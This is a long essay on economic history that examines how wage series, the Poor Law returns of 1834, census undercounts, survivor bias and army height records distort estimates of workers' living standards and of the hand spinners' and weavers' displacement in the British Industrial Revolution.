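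These men usually received food and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued this at the price of Allen's "respectability basket", a year's supply of goods for one adult that includes 234 kg of bread, 26 kg of meat and 182 litres of beer, with some linen, fuel and rent. They then divided the total by the price of the same basket, which gives the number of baskets that a man's income could buy:

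real income = (cash + price of basket) ÷ price of basket = 1 + cash ÷ price of basket

In the 1840s, average cash pay was 5,387 pence and the basket cost 1,901, so a man's income came to 3.83 baskets, including one for board and lodging. The formula always counts board and lodging as exactly one basket, so the series would not fall if employers served worse food.

Humphries and Weisdorf then divide the yearly income by Clark's day rate for farm workers to find how many days a casual labourer needed to work to earn the same amount. For the 1840s, that means about 7,289 pence divided by 20.65 pence a day, or 353 days. This gives the true working year only if day workers and yearly workers earned the same amount over a year. The argument that they did relies on arbitrage, meaning that if one kind of contract paid better, workers would move to it and employers away from it until the advantage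 disappeared.

On this method the working year grew from under 150 days in much of the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. The decades around industrialisation look like this:

| Decade | Yearly payments in sample | Yearly income, in baskets | Day rate × 250, in baskets | Days needed to match yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 60 | 2.34 | 2.38 | 246 |
| 1780s | 152 | 2.89 | 2.37 | 305 |
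| 1800s | 29 | 2.86 | 2.24 | 320 |
| 1810s | 67 | 2.94 | 2.31 | 319 |
| 1820s | 69 | 3.62 | 2.64 | 344 |
| 1840s | 20 | 3.83 | 2.71 | 353 |

Between the 1750s and the 1840s, the real income of workers hired by the year rose by 64%, while income estimated by multiplying the day rate by 250 days rose by only 14%. Yearly workers' income rose by 33% from the 1780s to the 1840s, so Engels' pause nearly disappears in this series. Humphries and Weisdorf calculate that labour's share of national income fell below 60% in early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65%, which they call a "more nuanced" version of the pause. They add that workers probably achieved these gains by working more days a year.

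Even in this series, real income was almost the same in the 1810s as in the 1780s, and then rose by 23% in the 1820s. Cash pay rose by only 4% between the 1810s and the 1820s, so nearly all of the increase came from cheaper food and other goods after the wars with France. The choice of dates also matters here. Comparing the single years 1780 and 1840 gives a rise of 17%, about half the rise between the decade averages.

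The sample is also very thin for the years that matter most to the pause, with only 223 payments after 1800, 20 of them from the 1840s. To check the value they put on board and lodging, Humphries and Weisdorf looked for employers who had paid cash in its place. The two values usually matched fairly well. But in their only case from the 1790s, the cash payment was about 54% above the price of the basket, and they have no later cases.

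### Did day workers earn as much?

The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt the arbitrage assumption. A labourer who took only Sundays off could work about 313 days a year, fewer than the 353 needed to match a yearly worker's pay. Some yearly workers probably did work on Sundays, since the sample includes herdsmen and horsemen, and animals need feeding every day, but casual labourers had less chance of Sunday work. Clark's day rates leave out the higher pay at harvest, so the true number of days needed was somewhat lower. Even so, many day workers in the 1840s seem to have earned less over the year than men with yearly contracts.

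Humphries and Weisdorf tested what happens if the two groups earned different amounts. They calculated the income of the average unskilled man as

average income = [α + (1 − α) × β] × income of yearly workers

where α is the share of wage earners on yearly contracts, and β is a day worker's yearly income divided by a yearly worker's. They estimate that α fell from 46% in the 1260s to about 25% in the 1680s and 16% in the 1850s. For β they assume 1.05 from 1700 onwards, on the view that day workers needed a premium for the risk of going without work. The bracket for the 1850s is then 0.16 + 0.84 × 1.05, or 1.04. The average man earned 4% more than a yearly worker, and the trend hardly changes.

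This test assumes that day workers earned at least as much as yearly workers. If day workers instead found 250 days of work every year, their income would rise from 2.37 baskets in the 1780s to 2.71 in the 1840s. If about a fifth of wage earners had yearly contracts in the 1780s and a sixth in the 1840s, the average for all wage earners would rise from about 2.47 baskets to 2.90, or 17%. Roughly half of the 33% gain therefore depends on day workers finding many more days of work, an increase nobody has observed directly.

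Competition for workers also seems to have done little to even out pay in the best-documented English labour market. Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2023), in *Nominal wage patterns, monopsony, and labour market power in early modern England*, found that St Paul's paid its labourers 16 pence a day in winter and 18 in summer from 1676 to 1748. A shipwright's labourer at the Royal Dockyards earned 13 pence in the 1770s, the same as before 1660. In 1707 labourers earned 13 pence at the dockyards, 14 at London Bridge and 16 to 18 at St Paul's, although the sites were within an hour's walk of each other. If workers had moved freely to the best offer, gaps like these should not have lasted for decades.

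Paker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the fixed rates is monopsony, meaning that employers had the power to set wages because workers could not easily go elsewhere. Stable prices can't explain the rates, because the price of wheat rose by almost 75% between 1676 and 1678. A shortage of small coins may explain why employers changed pay in steps of 2 pence, but they could still change it. Custom is also a weak explanation, because a customary wage should have been similar at neighbouring sites.

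Their main evidence comes from large London employers before 1775, while Humphries and Weisdorf's comes mainly from the countryside. A village labourer may have known every farmer in the parish and found it easier to compare offers than a stranger in London did, or he may have had only one farmer to choose from. The London evidence means that historians need to demonstrate arbitrage rather than assume it, but it doesn't show that arbitrage failed in the countryside.

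### Women's pay and the quality of work

According to Humphries and Weisdorf's figures, an unskilled man did not earn enough to keep an average family of two adults and three children at the standard of Allen's basket until the nineteenth century. Families needed other earnings, such as a wife's pay for spinning, and most wage series leave these out.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2015), in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, built two series for women, one from casual work by the day or week and one from yearly service. They could compare the casual series with unskilled men's wages to track the gender pay gap. The two series also show that from the Black Death until the late 1500s, casual work paid women more than the equivalent in yearly service, though casual workers risked periods without work. This evidence is too early to reveal much about industrialisation, but it is another reason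 not to assume that casual work and yearly service paid the same.

Evidence from the industrial period suggests that women on yearly contracts did worse than men. Kaiser (2025) found that the real wages of female servants in England and Wales fell substantially in the early nineteenth century and stagnated over the whole period from 1780 to 1834. The men on yearly contracts in Humphries and Weisdorf's study gained about 31% between the 1780s and the 1830s. The two studies use different records, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a forecaster who applied the men's figure to whole households would probably be too optimistic. Kaiser also found that servants' money wages clustered more at particular amounts as living costs rose, and interprets this as a sign that employers had gained power over pay.

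Better wage figures for women still would not show what the work was like. Kempster's masons worked about 11 hours a day hauling and fitting stone, and most could not be sure of still having a job a few months later. In 2025 Benjamin Schneider, the historian of hand spinning, published Historical Job Quality Indicators, with a codebook that lets researchers describe jobs from different periods in the same terms. These indicators are better suited than wages alone to testing the smooth-adjustment claim, because "comparable work" means more than comparable pay. But where nobody wrote down the hours or dangers of a trade, researchers still have to leave a gap or rely on whatever witnesses there were, who may have been trying to persuade.

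A weaver might earn 24 pence a day for 250 days, or £25 a year, and then lose his trade to a machine. If he finds labouring work at 18 pence a day and works 330 days, he makes £24 15s. Judged by yearly income, he has recovered almost completely, although his daily pay has fallen by a quarter. If he finds only 150 days of labouring, he makes £11 5s, but a historian who multiplies his day rate by 250 will credit him with £18 15s.

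Assuming a fixed working year can therefore mislead in either direction. If the year really lengthened, the 250-day convention understates income growth for entrants and later cohorts in steady work. It also makes the past look better than it was for displaced incumbents who spent months between employers. Yearly incomes correct that understatement, but they count a longer working year as a gain, which makes the past look too favorable when the question is whether people found comparable work. Men's pay, whether daily or yearly, also makes household recovery look easier than it was wherever women's earnings fell behind.

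## Which displaced trades left records

In 1834 a parliamentary committee took evidence on Britain's hand-loom weavers, who had petitioned for help as their pay collapsed. The minutes run to more than 8,000 numbered questions and answers. In the same year a Royal Commission on poor relief published replies from parishes across the country. Vicars, farmers and parish officers mentioned, among many other things, whether local women had any work. Women in many of those parishes had once earned money by spinning, but hardly any of the replies came from labouring people.

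Clark's wage index includes neither spinners nor weavers, so forecasters have to learn about both trades from other records. The weavers left better records than the spinners, even though far more people had worked as spinners.

### Counting the spinners

A hand spinner twisted wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel, usually at home, and a merchant paid her by the pound. Spinners had no guild, and few merchants' account books survive. From about 1770, machines driven by water and later by steam took over the work, starting with cotton, the easiest fibre to mechanise. Output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

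According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, about 700,000 people, or 8% of Britain's population, were spinners around 1770. Spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming. In the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population held the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other kinds of work. He calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined.

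His percentages come from populations of very different sizes, so numbers of people are easier to compare. Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, so the new factories employed at most about 100,000 women and girls. After eighty years of growth, that was one factory job for every seven spinners of 1770.

Nobody counted spinners at the time, so historians estimate their number by dividing the amount of fibre Britain processed by the amount one spinner could spin. Suppose Britain spun 100 million pounds of fibre a year and each spinner worked 50 weeks. At 6 pounds a week per spinner, the work would have required about 333,000 people, but at 2.5 pounds it would have required 800,000.

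Published estimates vary about as widely. The historian Craig Muldrew estimated over a million by 1750. Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* cites a range of 1.18 to 1.38 million for the 1770s. Their 2018 article for the British Academy gives more than 500,000 for 1750, assuming everyone worked full time. Schneider's 700,000 is towards the lower end, so his case doesn't depend on a high estimate.

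### From Arthur Young's tours to the Poor Law returns

Britain had no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get in particular places. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew more than 2,200 observations from them.

The farming writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half the places he described. Women could find work almost everywhere. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who studied the condition of the poor, covered fewer places and found only a handful where women had little work or only seasonal work. By 1834 women's work was much scarcer. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the Poor Law commissioners, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 19% seasonal work (some parishes reported both), and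 14% none.

Schneider also compared the parishes that appear in both Young's tours and the 1834 returns. Around 1770 more than 40% of them had spinning, and only one parish had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, half reported little or irregular work, and more than 20% reported seasonal work. The seasonal pattern fits the loss of spinning, because women who weeded and harvested in summer had spun in winter and now had no work for months.

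The 2023 version dates the first effects on women and households to the 1780s, but Eden's survey shows that work was still available in most places in 1797, possibly because wool and flax were mechanized later than cotton. If most of the damage came after 1797, it came in the same decades as the end of the French wars, a farm depression and very fast population growth, which makes it harder to tell how much of it the machines caused.

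### Who answered in 1834

*The 1832 Poor Law Commission's Answers to Rural Queries*, a study of the parish of Goudhurst in Kent, describes the respondents as farmers, lawyers, vicars, overseers of the poor and others with a position in the parish. Of more than 1,200 parishes, only Waterbeach in Cambridgeshire sent answers from a labourer, a gardener called John Denson.

An overseer who had spent heavily on relief had an interest in reporting that there was no work, because he could use it to defend himself. But the commission's investigators began with the hypothesis that indiscriminate relief was widespread and harmful, according to The Peel Web's *The 1832 Commission of Enquiry into the operation of the Poor Laws*, so anyone who wanted to please them would have blamed idleness. Reports of scarce work are somewhat more believable because they contradicted what the commission expected to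 hear.

Non-response is the bigger problem. The Peel Web reports that only about 10% of the questionnaires came back, covering some 20% of the population, so the parishes that replied must have had, on average, more than twice as many people as those that didn't. Parishes with a serious relief problem may also have been keener to reply. If work was scarce in 34% of the parishes that answered but only 17% of the others, the national figure would be about 19%. Matching parishes with Young's tours corrects for the two surveys covering different places, but not for non-response, because only parishes that replied in 1834 can be matched.

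So 34% is a poor estimate of the national rate. The complete disappearance of spinning from the matched parishes is much stronger evidence, since only very odd patterns of response could produce it by accident.

### Population, farming or choice

Population growth could have left women short of work even if no job had disappeared, because a village with the same farms and more families has less work for each woman. Growth can't explain why the spinning work disappeared, but it probably made the shortage of other work worse.

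Problems in the farm economy are a more serious rival explanation. Humphries and Schneider themselves note that spinning collapsed at a time when arable farming needed fewer workers. Mark Blaug, in *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), argued that poor relief was a response to structural unemployment and very low wages in a lagging rural economy. The introduction to Ivy Pinchbeck's *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850* adds that women who lost grazing land and firewood to enclosure needed paid day labour, which was scarce in many areas.

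The matched parishes suggest that farming also played a part. Half of them were short of work in 1834, but Young had recorded spinning in only a little over 40%. Even if every parish that lost spinning ended up short of work, a few others did too, unless Young had missed some spinners. The two causes also made each other worse, because women had fallen back on spinning when the farms didn't need them. Comparing parishes with and without spinning in 1770 would help separate the two causes, since a farm depression should have hurt both groups.

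In 1834, several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the commissioners had not asked about it. Humphries and Schneider call these remarks nostalgic, and people may remember a lost trade as better than it was. But the remarks still show that local people connected the lack of work with the disappearance of spinning wheels.

Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, dispute some scholars' view that women left paid work by choice because their husbands earned more and they preferred to run the home. They argue that spinning disappeared before men's earnings had risen much. Even in the comparatively optimistic series for men on yearly contracts, earnings barely changed between the 1780s and the 1810s. They did rise in the 1820s, so some wives may have chosen to stop working by 1834. But if many had done so, employers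 would have had to compete for the women who remained, and women's pay should have risen. Kaiser found that the real wages of female servants fell in the early nineteenth century, which points to a lack of jobs.

Two contemporaries gave very different accounts of spinners' poverty, and neither seems to have consulted a spinner. A pamphlet of about 1794, which Fordham University reproduces, claims that twenty girls with machines did the work of 2,000 women and children. The pamphleteer worried that factory girls would never learn to mend clothes or keep house, and thought that spinning in a cold cottage made girls hardy. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, quotes a writer who believed that the idler women were content to live on parish relief "and even destroyed their wheels".

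The 1834 returns also provide little evidence about what happened to the spinners of 1770, and better responses would not have changed that. A woman who was 20 when Young passed through would have been 84 by 1834. Most of the women short of work then had entered the workforce too late to spin for a living, or had done so only as girls. The returns are therefore good evidence about places and later cohorts.

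### How much a spinner earned

The best evidence on what these women lost comes from a dispute about Allen's high-wage argument, which he applied to spinning machines. He assumed that a hard-working, full-time spinner could produce a pound of yarn a day and earn 8 pence for it. Humphries and Schneider collected thousands of payments and found that most spinners earned only 3 or 4 pence a day. They estimated normal output at about 2.5 pounds a week.

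Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that he had never thought the typical spinner earned 8 pence a day. He had assumed that she worked 40% of full time, which would mean she earned 3.2 pence a day and spun 2.4 pounds of yarn a week instead of six. The two sides therefore almost agree on how much a typical spinner produced and earned, but they disagree about whether she worked short hours at a decent rate or long hours at a very low one.

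The surviving records can't easily settle this because of who kept them. Much of the evidence on output comes from a workhouse in Ely, a spinning school in Lincolnshire, a charitable scheme in Northamptonshire and parish accounts. People who spend charitable or public money usually have to account for it, so they keep books. The papers of one commercial clothier, Thomas Griggs of Essex, survive only because his family had a dispute that went to court.

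Allen objected that this sample was bound to make spinners look unproductive. Children attended spinning schools because they couldn't yet spin, and parishes gave work to women who couldn't support themselves. He pointed to a business in Newbury whose workers spun more than 10 pounds a week in 1628–30. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answered that the Newbury business had also begun as a charity and its workers spun poor-quality wool for about 2 pence a pound.

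Griggs's cashbook is a better test than Newbury. Over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759, it lists payments to 69 named spinners, who spun an average of 3.36 pounds a week. That is three times the output at Ely, where the yarn was finer, so Allen was right to worry about who was in the sample. But even the best quarter of Griggs's spinners averaged only 4.13 pounds, well short of six pounds.

The spinners may, however, have been working part time. A Widow Watson brought Griggs 63 pounds of yarn over the 32 weeks, often calling more than once a week, but his book doesn't record how many hours she spun. Humphries and Schneider argue that if part-time work had been common, married women would have produced much less than single women, whereas the gap was at most 25%. Allen replied that the gap would also be small if nearly everyone worked part time. He is right that this comparison can't show whether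 part-time work was rare or nearly universal.

Humphries and Schneider even drew the opposite conclusion to Allen's from the same footnote by Richard Guest, a historian of the cotton trade. Guest wrote in 1823 that spinning a pound of cotton had cost 9 pence in 1760. Allen divided this by a female servant's daily wage of about 8.3 pence and concluded that a pound took 1.09 days, or about 0.92 pounds a day. Humphries and Schneider used another detail from Guest, that a weaver needed 14 days to use up 12 pounds of yarn, which three adults prepared and spun. If half of their labour went into spinning, they were equivalent to 1.5 full-time spinners, each producing 12 ÷ (14 × 1.5), or 0.57 pounds a day. Guest was writing about sixty years after 1760, and nobody knows where he got his numbers.

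Thomas Jefferson measured spinning output more directly. He made enslaved women spin through all the daylight hours and recorded a daily output of about 8 ounces of cotton, 15 of wool and 19 of linen. On that evidence, a pound a day was close to the limit for coarse wool and about double what a spinner could produce in cotton, the fibre that machines took over first.

The enlarged data set in *Losing the Thread* has 4,283 wages. In a regression that allows for the year, the fibre and the type of worker, pay in account books was 63% of what outside observers such as Young reported (a coefficient of −0.457 on the logarithm of the wage). These observers tended to describe what a "brisk" or industrious girl could make. Humphries and Schneider think that a figure of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s, which Allen once used and later dropped, probably came from one remark by Young.

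This finding raises a problem for Schneider's later work, which relies on Young to show that women had plenty of work in 1770. A traveller can see a spinning wheel more easily than he can check a wage, so Young is probably more reliable about whether women were spinning than about what they earned. But if he overstated how much work they had, the decline in women's work between 1770 and 1834 was smaller than it appears.

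The loss to households was serious on either side's figures. A spinner earning 3.2 pence a day for six days brought home about 19 pence a week, which was about a quarter of a couple's income if her husband earned a farm labourer's 5 shillings (60 pence). Allen agrees that the loss did damage. He calls the spinners the first example of mass technological unemployment, and the loss of their earnings a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century.

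### The weavers' wage series

The weavers' decline is much easier to follow. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) uses wage figures for the cotton trade that the statistician George Wood published in 1910. MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) reports that a hand-loom weaver earned about twice as much as a factory worker in 1806 and 25% less by 1820. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the weaver's pay fell from 240 pence a week to 99 over the same period, while factory pay stayed around 120 to 130 pence. In real terms, weavers' wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling.

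Hundreds of thousands of people stayed in the trade anyway. Acemoglu and Johnson think that some weavers refused factory jobs because of the conditions and the loss of independence. But for at least the first twenty years of the century, the factories had few jobs for them, and Lancashire had no other booming industry.

Starting in 1806 makes the fall in weavers' wages look steeper than a longer view would. As Allen explains in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, factory spinning had produced so much cheap yarn since the 1780s that demand for weavers soared and their earnings rose. The 1806 wage was high partly because of the machines that had ruined the hand spinners. A weaver's family in Lancashire might have lost the wife's spinning income but gained more from the husband's loom, while a farm labourer's family in Suffolk lost the spinning income without any such gain.

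Knowable also repeats an old claim that many displaced spinners moved into weaving. Some in the northern textile districts probably did move into weaving, which was the next trade that machines destroyed. But most of the new weaving work went to men in the North, and Schneider's parish evidence makes the claim implausible for spinners elsewhere.

Power looms can't fully explain the timing of the fall in wages either. Wages had collapsed by 1820, but the number of hand-loom weavers didn't drop until the 1830s, so overcrowding in the trade must have contributed. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that Irish immigrants competed severely for work in the west of Scotland. Wood's figures give the average pay for hand-loom work each year, whoever was doing it. If a man who wove in 1806 had become a shopkeeper by 1815, the 1815 figure omits his income but includes that of a newcomer who took over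 his loom at half the pay. The series therefore probably makes the weavers of 1806 look worse off as a group than they were, by an amount that depends on how many left the trade.

### Protest as a source of records

Much of what historians know about displaced workers comes from records of unrest. When the Luddites broke machines, magistrates wrote to the Home Office, informers sent in reports, and courts took evidence. The papers the government kept describe many threats, meetings and grievances, but they are much less useful for finding out what a stocking knitter was earning five years later. Informers also had an interest in making every gathering sound like a plot.

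Official records of petitions and riots are likely to over-represent harsh cases, because people who find decent work quickly have less reason to protest. Suppose machines arrive in twenty trades, and five suffer badly while fifteen recover within a few years. If four of the five and three of the fifteen end in petitions or riots, a historian working from the official files will find seven trades, 57% of which suffered badly, compared with 25% of all twenty.

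But protest also depends on whether people can organise. Spinners and their families attacked machines in the 1770s, and in 1780 Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire. A booklet published that year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament did nothing for the spinners, partly because cheap yarn benefited male weavers. Later, women who spun in scattered cottages had little chance to act together, while merchants in Suffolk met once a year to agree what to pay them. When merchants squeezed their pay, some spinners protested by keeping back part of the wool, which was meant to leave no record.

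The example of the twenty trades therefore applies only to groups that were similarly able to make themselves heard. Among organised male trades, the famous cases probably fared worse than average. But the spinners suffered badly and are missing from most histories of technology, so a trade's obscurity doesn't show that it adjusted well.

### Women's work in the census

Later censuses counted everyone, but they recorded work by asking for a person's occupation. That question suited a bootmaker or, later, a telephone operator, but not a woman who weeded in May, harvested in August and took in washing over the winter. The 1841 census told householders they need not give an occupation for a wife who helped her husband without wages. Schneider notes that few women had a single source of income, let alone a formal occupation.

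The effect of undercounting depends on what a historian compares. Suppose 60 women in a village earn money in 1770 and 40 do so in 1851, but the 1851 census lists only 25 of the 40. A historian who compares the census with a full estimate for 1770 will find 35 jobs lost, when the true number is 20. A historian who counts only recognised occupations at both dates may find no loss, because the spinners were never counted.

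Schneider's comparison of spinning with factory work is fairly reliable, because censuses record regular factory jobs best. His suggestion that women's paid employment didn't return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s is less reliable, because it depends on how completely sources two centuries apart recorded casual work.

On The Economist's figures, total employment still rose by 167% between 1760 and 1860. If the count for 1760 left out all 700,000 spinners, adding them back lowers the rise to about 131%. Omitting the spinners barely affects the claim that total employment recovers, but it makes the past look much better than it was for later cohorts of women and for households and villages that lost a second income. It probably does the same for the displaced spinners themselves, though the evidence is less direct. The weavers' wage series and the Luddite files have the opposite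 bias, and a forecaster who treats them as typical will be too gloomy about how displaced men in organised trades usually fared.

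## How deaths and selective samples distort averages

Even in a trade with good records, an average covers only the people whom somebody managed to count. Of the men who wove cotton by hand in 1806, some had died by 1820 and others had left the district. The effect of their absence depends on how many people are missing and how differently they fared from the rest:

true average = (observed average × share observed) + (missing people's average × share missing)

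Suppose a historian looks for 1,000 displaced workers ten years after they lost their trade and finds 700, who have lost 5% of their income on average. If the missing 300 lost 40%, the true loss is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40, or 15.5%, about three times the loss in the records. (Averaging percentages like this assumes that everyone started with about the same income.)

The error equals the missing share multiplied by the gap between the two groups, here 0.3 × 35, or 10.5 percentage points. Even a large missing share causes no error if the missing people fared like everyone else. The true loss is 3.5% if the 300 lost nothing and 33.5% if they lost everything. It could be below 3.5% if many of them emigrated and prospered.

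As with the building contractors' margins, an error of this kind distorts a trend only if its size changes over time.

### The missing poor

Poor people tend to die younger, so surveys of the living include too few of them. Suppose a town has 100 poor and 100 better-off people aged 40, and twenty years later 40 of the poor and 70 of the others are still alive. The poverty rate among the survivors is 40 out of 110, or 36%. If the poor had survived at the same rate as the others, 30 more of them would be alive and the poverty rate would be 50%. Economists call those 30 people the "missing poor".

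To correct an average for deaths, researchers have to assume how the people who died would have fared had they lived. Some studies of old-age poverty assigned each of these people the last income they had received. That ignores the chance that they would have climbed out of poverty or fallen into it.

Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2021), in *Counting the Missing Poor in Pre-Industrial Societies*, extended the problem over many generations. A poor person who dies in childhood has no children or grandchildren, so they are missing too. Poor families may also have had fewer births. Their model divides adults into poor and non-poor, and three numbers fix the long-run poverty rate:

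- how many surviving children non-poor families have for each one in poor families
- the chance that a non-poor family's child falls into poverty
- the chance that a poor family's child escapes it

For England, the first number comes from research on families between 1500 and 1779. Women in the richest third had 4.1 surviving children on average, and women in the poorest third had 2.8. If the poorest third counts as poor, non-poor families had 1.286 times as many surviving children as poor families.

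The poverty rate comes from Gregory King's table of English incomes in 1688, as later historians corrected it. Paupers and vagrants made up 24.2% of families, and 48.2% had less than half the average income. Lefebvre and colleagues used both figures and their midpoint, 36.2%.

Nobody knows how often the children of non-poor families fell into poverty, so they tried 10%, 30% and 50%. For each, they worked out what share of poor children must have escaped to produce the recorded poverty rate. Then they asked what would have happened if both groups had raised equal numbers of children. In that case the long-run rate simplifies to

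corrected poverty rate = chance of falling ÷ (chance of falling + chance of escaping)

With recorded poverty of 24.2% and a 10% chance of falling, the chance of escaping must have been 18.6%. The corrected rate is 10 ÷ 28.6, or 35%. The same formula gives the other results:

| Recorded poverty, England | Corrected, if 10% fall into poverty | Corrected, if 30% fall | Corrected, if 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
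| 24.2% | 35% | 23% | no solution |
| 36.2% | 69% | 38% | 34% |
| 48.2% | 99% | 53% | 48% |

The correction can raise or lower the poverty rate because some children of non-poor families became poor. The larger size of these families lowered the national poverty rate only if their children were less likely than average to become poor. If 30% of their children became poor when the national rate was 24.2%, the extra children raised recorded poverty, and removing them lowers it slightly.

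Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the bias at between minus 1 and plus 50 percentage points. The top of that range deserves little weight, because it requires only one poor child in a thousand to have escaped poverty. Even then, their model produces a poverty rate of about 45%, not the recorded 48.2%. The cases where the correction lowers poverty by a point or more are just as implausible, because they require over 95% of poor children to have escaped. Excluding these extremes, and the one case where only about 4% escaped, the correction ranges from about zero to 11 points. Recorded poverty in England was therefore probably too low, though perhaps not by much.

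The correction is smaller in France. Parish records from 41 villages show 3.1 surviving children per marriage in both the poorest and the richest third, and 3.4 in the middle third, so non-poor families had only about 5% more surviving children than poor ones. With recorded poverty of 51.4%, the correction adds 5.4 points if 10% of non-poor children became poor, and almost nothing if half did.

The model assumes that birth rates, death rates and social mobility stay constant, so it can't describe the Industrial Revolution. But it is relevant to the pre-industrial baseline. If poverty before industrialisation was worse than the records show, a comparison with later decades makes industrialisation look worse than it was, unless the later records miss as many poor people. Better survival can also raise recorded poverty. In the town above, if 70 of the poor had lived to 60 instead of 40, the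 poverty rate would have risen from 36% to 50% without anyone becoming poorer.

Deaths have the opposite effect on averages for displaced workers. If hardship killed some former weavers early, a later survey would leave out many of the people who suffered most. Researchers can correct the average by including the dead at the incomes they would probably have earned, but this still treats an early death as no worse than a low wage.

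### Height and the Antebellum Puzzle

Adult height depends partly on how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. Armies and prisons measured people long before governments surveyed incomes, so historians have used height to check wage series that disagree about the same decades.

*Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019) cites estimates that average American income grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860. Yet the recorded heights of American men began to fall with those born in the 1830s. Historians call this the Antebellum Puzzle, after the decades before the American Civil War of 1861–65. Researchers also found declines in height in Britain, Sweden and the Habsburg Empire. They blamed expensive food, disease in growing cities, rising inequality and harder work. These findings strengthened the pessimists' case about early industrial growth.

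Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, pointed out that all four countries filled their armies with volunteers. A man enlists when the army offers him more than civilian life does. Taller men tend to earn more as civilians, partly because good health in childhood makes people both taller and more productive. When civilian jobs improve, the army loses more of its taller candidates, and the average height of recruits falls.

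In a hypothetical country, half the men are 70 inches tall and half are 66, so the average is 68. At first 10% of each group enlists, and recruits also average 68 inches. Then civilian pay improves, mostly for the taller men, and only 5% of them enlist. A third of the recruits are now tall, so the average height in the army's records falls by 0.7 inches to 67.3, even though the average for all men is still 68.

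Historians can't fix this just by adjusting for occupation. If army records include too many labourers, historians can give each labourer less weight. But the labourers who enlisted may have been shorter than those who stayed at home, and adjusting for occupation won't correct for that. Prison records have a similar problem. They include a man's height only if he had allegedly committed a crime, been arrested and been convicted, and any of these steps could select for shorter, poorer men.

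In a few cases, other evidence reveals the bias. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that Irish recruits to the East India Company's army were taller than English ones, although Ireland was poorer. They explained that Irishmen had fewer good alternatives to enlisting. In France, the average height of students at the elite École Polytechnique fell sharply in the 1820s and 1830s, while that of army conscripts rose slowly throughout the century. The decline in students' heights therefore probably reflects a change in who enrolled.

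### Volunteers, conscripts and prisoners

Conscription provides a better sample, because under near-universal conscription the army measured almost every young man, including those who never served. Bodenhorn and colleagues compared 169 samples from 101 historical studies and looked for any decade in which average height fell by at least 1 centimetre. (The abstract of Bodenhorn and colleagues' 2015 working paper describes the survey as covering more than 150 studies, which is closer to the number of samples.) The working paper gives these results:

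| Type of sample | At least one such fall | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts | 20% | 4% |
| Volunteers | 56% | 33% |
| Students | 57% | 15% |
| Prisoners | 70% | 35% |
| Other | 34% | 7% |

The conscript samples covered about five decades on average and the volunteer samples about four, so the conscript samples had more chances to show a fall. In the published article, after adjustment for each sample's length, size, region and period, volunteer samples were still about 45 percentage points more likely than conscript samples to show a fall.

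This is strong evidence that the type of sample matters, but weaker evidence about any particular country. Volunteer and conscript samples mostly come from different places, and heights may really have fallen in some countries that relied on volunteers. Even conscript samples leave out children who died before anyone measured them. If those children would have been short adults, the survivors' average is too high.

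Bodenhorn and colleagues also collected 21 North American samples covering roughly 1830 to 1890. The average fall in height, weighted by sample size, was only about 0.2 centimetres. Komlos and A'Hearn objected that ten of these samples came from groups whose heights nobody expected to fall, such as wealthy people, enslaved people whose owners had an interest in feeding them, and Canadians. Without those ten, the fall is 0.45 centimetres. A more serious objection is that food supplies recovered after the Civil War, so comparing 1830 with 1890 combines a decline with the recovery that followed. Komlos and A'Hearn are right that such a comparison can't measure a temporary decline. It also leaves out 13 studies that ended before 1890.

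### A test for selection

Bodenhorn and colleagues also devised a test that needs only the army's own records. Men born in 1839 had finished growing by age 23, so if enlistment had nothing to do with height, those who joined in 1862 should have been as tall, on average, as those who joined in 1863. But in four birth years from the Union Army, the northern side in the Civil War, average height fell by between half an inch and nearly an inch as age at enlistment rose.

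Historians had often relied on a different check, whether the heights in a sample formed the usual bell curve. *Theory and Diagnostics for Selection Biases in Historical Height Samples*, a companion paper, found in simulations that such checks rarely detect selection, so a sample that passes may still be biased.

Selection does not necessarily distort the trend, however. If recruits in 1864 were half an inch shorter than recruits in 1862 regardless of birth year, a historian can adjust for the half inch. A single adjustment doesn't work if the gap differs between birth years, so Bodenhorn and colleagues tested for that too. Both of their British Army samples failed this stricter test, as did the sample of free black Americans whom Virginia and Maryland required to register. The sample of Pennsylvania prisoners failed one version of the test and narrowly passed the other at the usual 5% threshold.

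The Union Army data passed when Bodenhorn and colleagues used the age each man gave at enlistment, but failed when they calculated age from his birth date. Komlos and A'Hearn argue that the enlistment ages are better because the birth dates came from pension applications made decades later. From 1890, they say, veterans over 65 could claim a pension without being disabled, which gave them a reason to add a few years to their ages.

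Komlos and A'Hearn agree that the later recruits were shorter, which an American statistician had noticed in 1869. They argue that this does not affect the trend and offer three further pieces of evidence.

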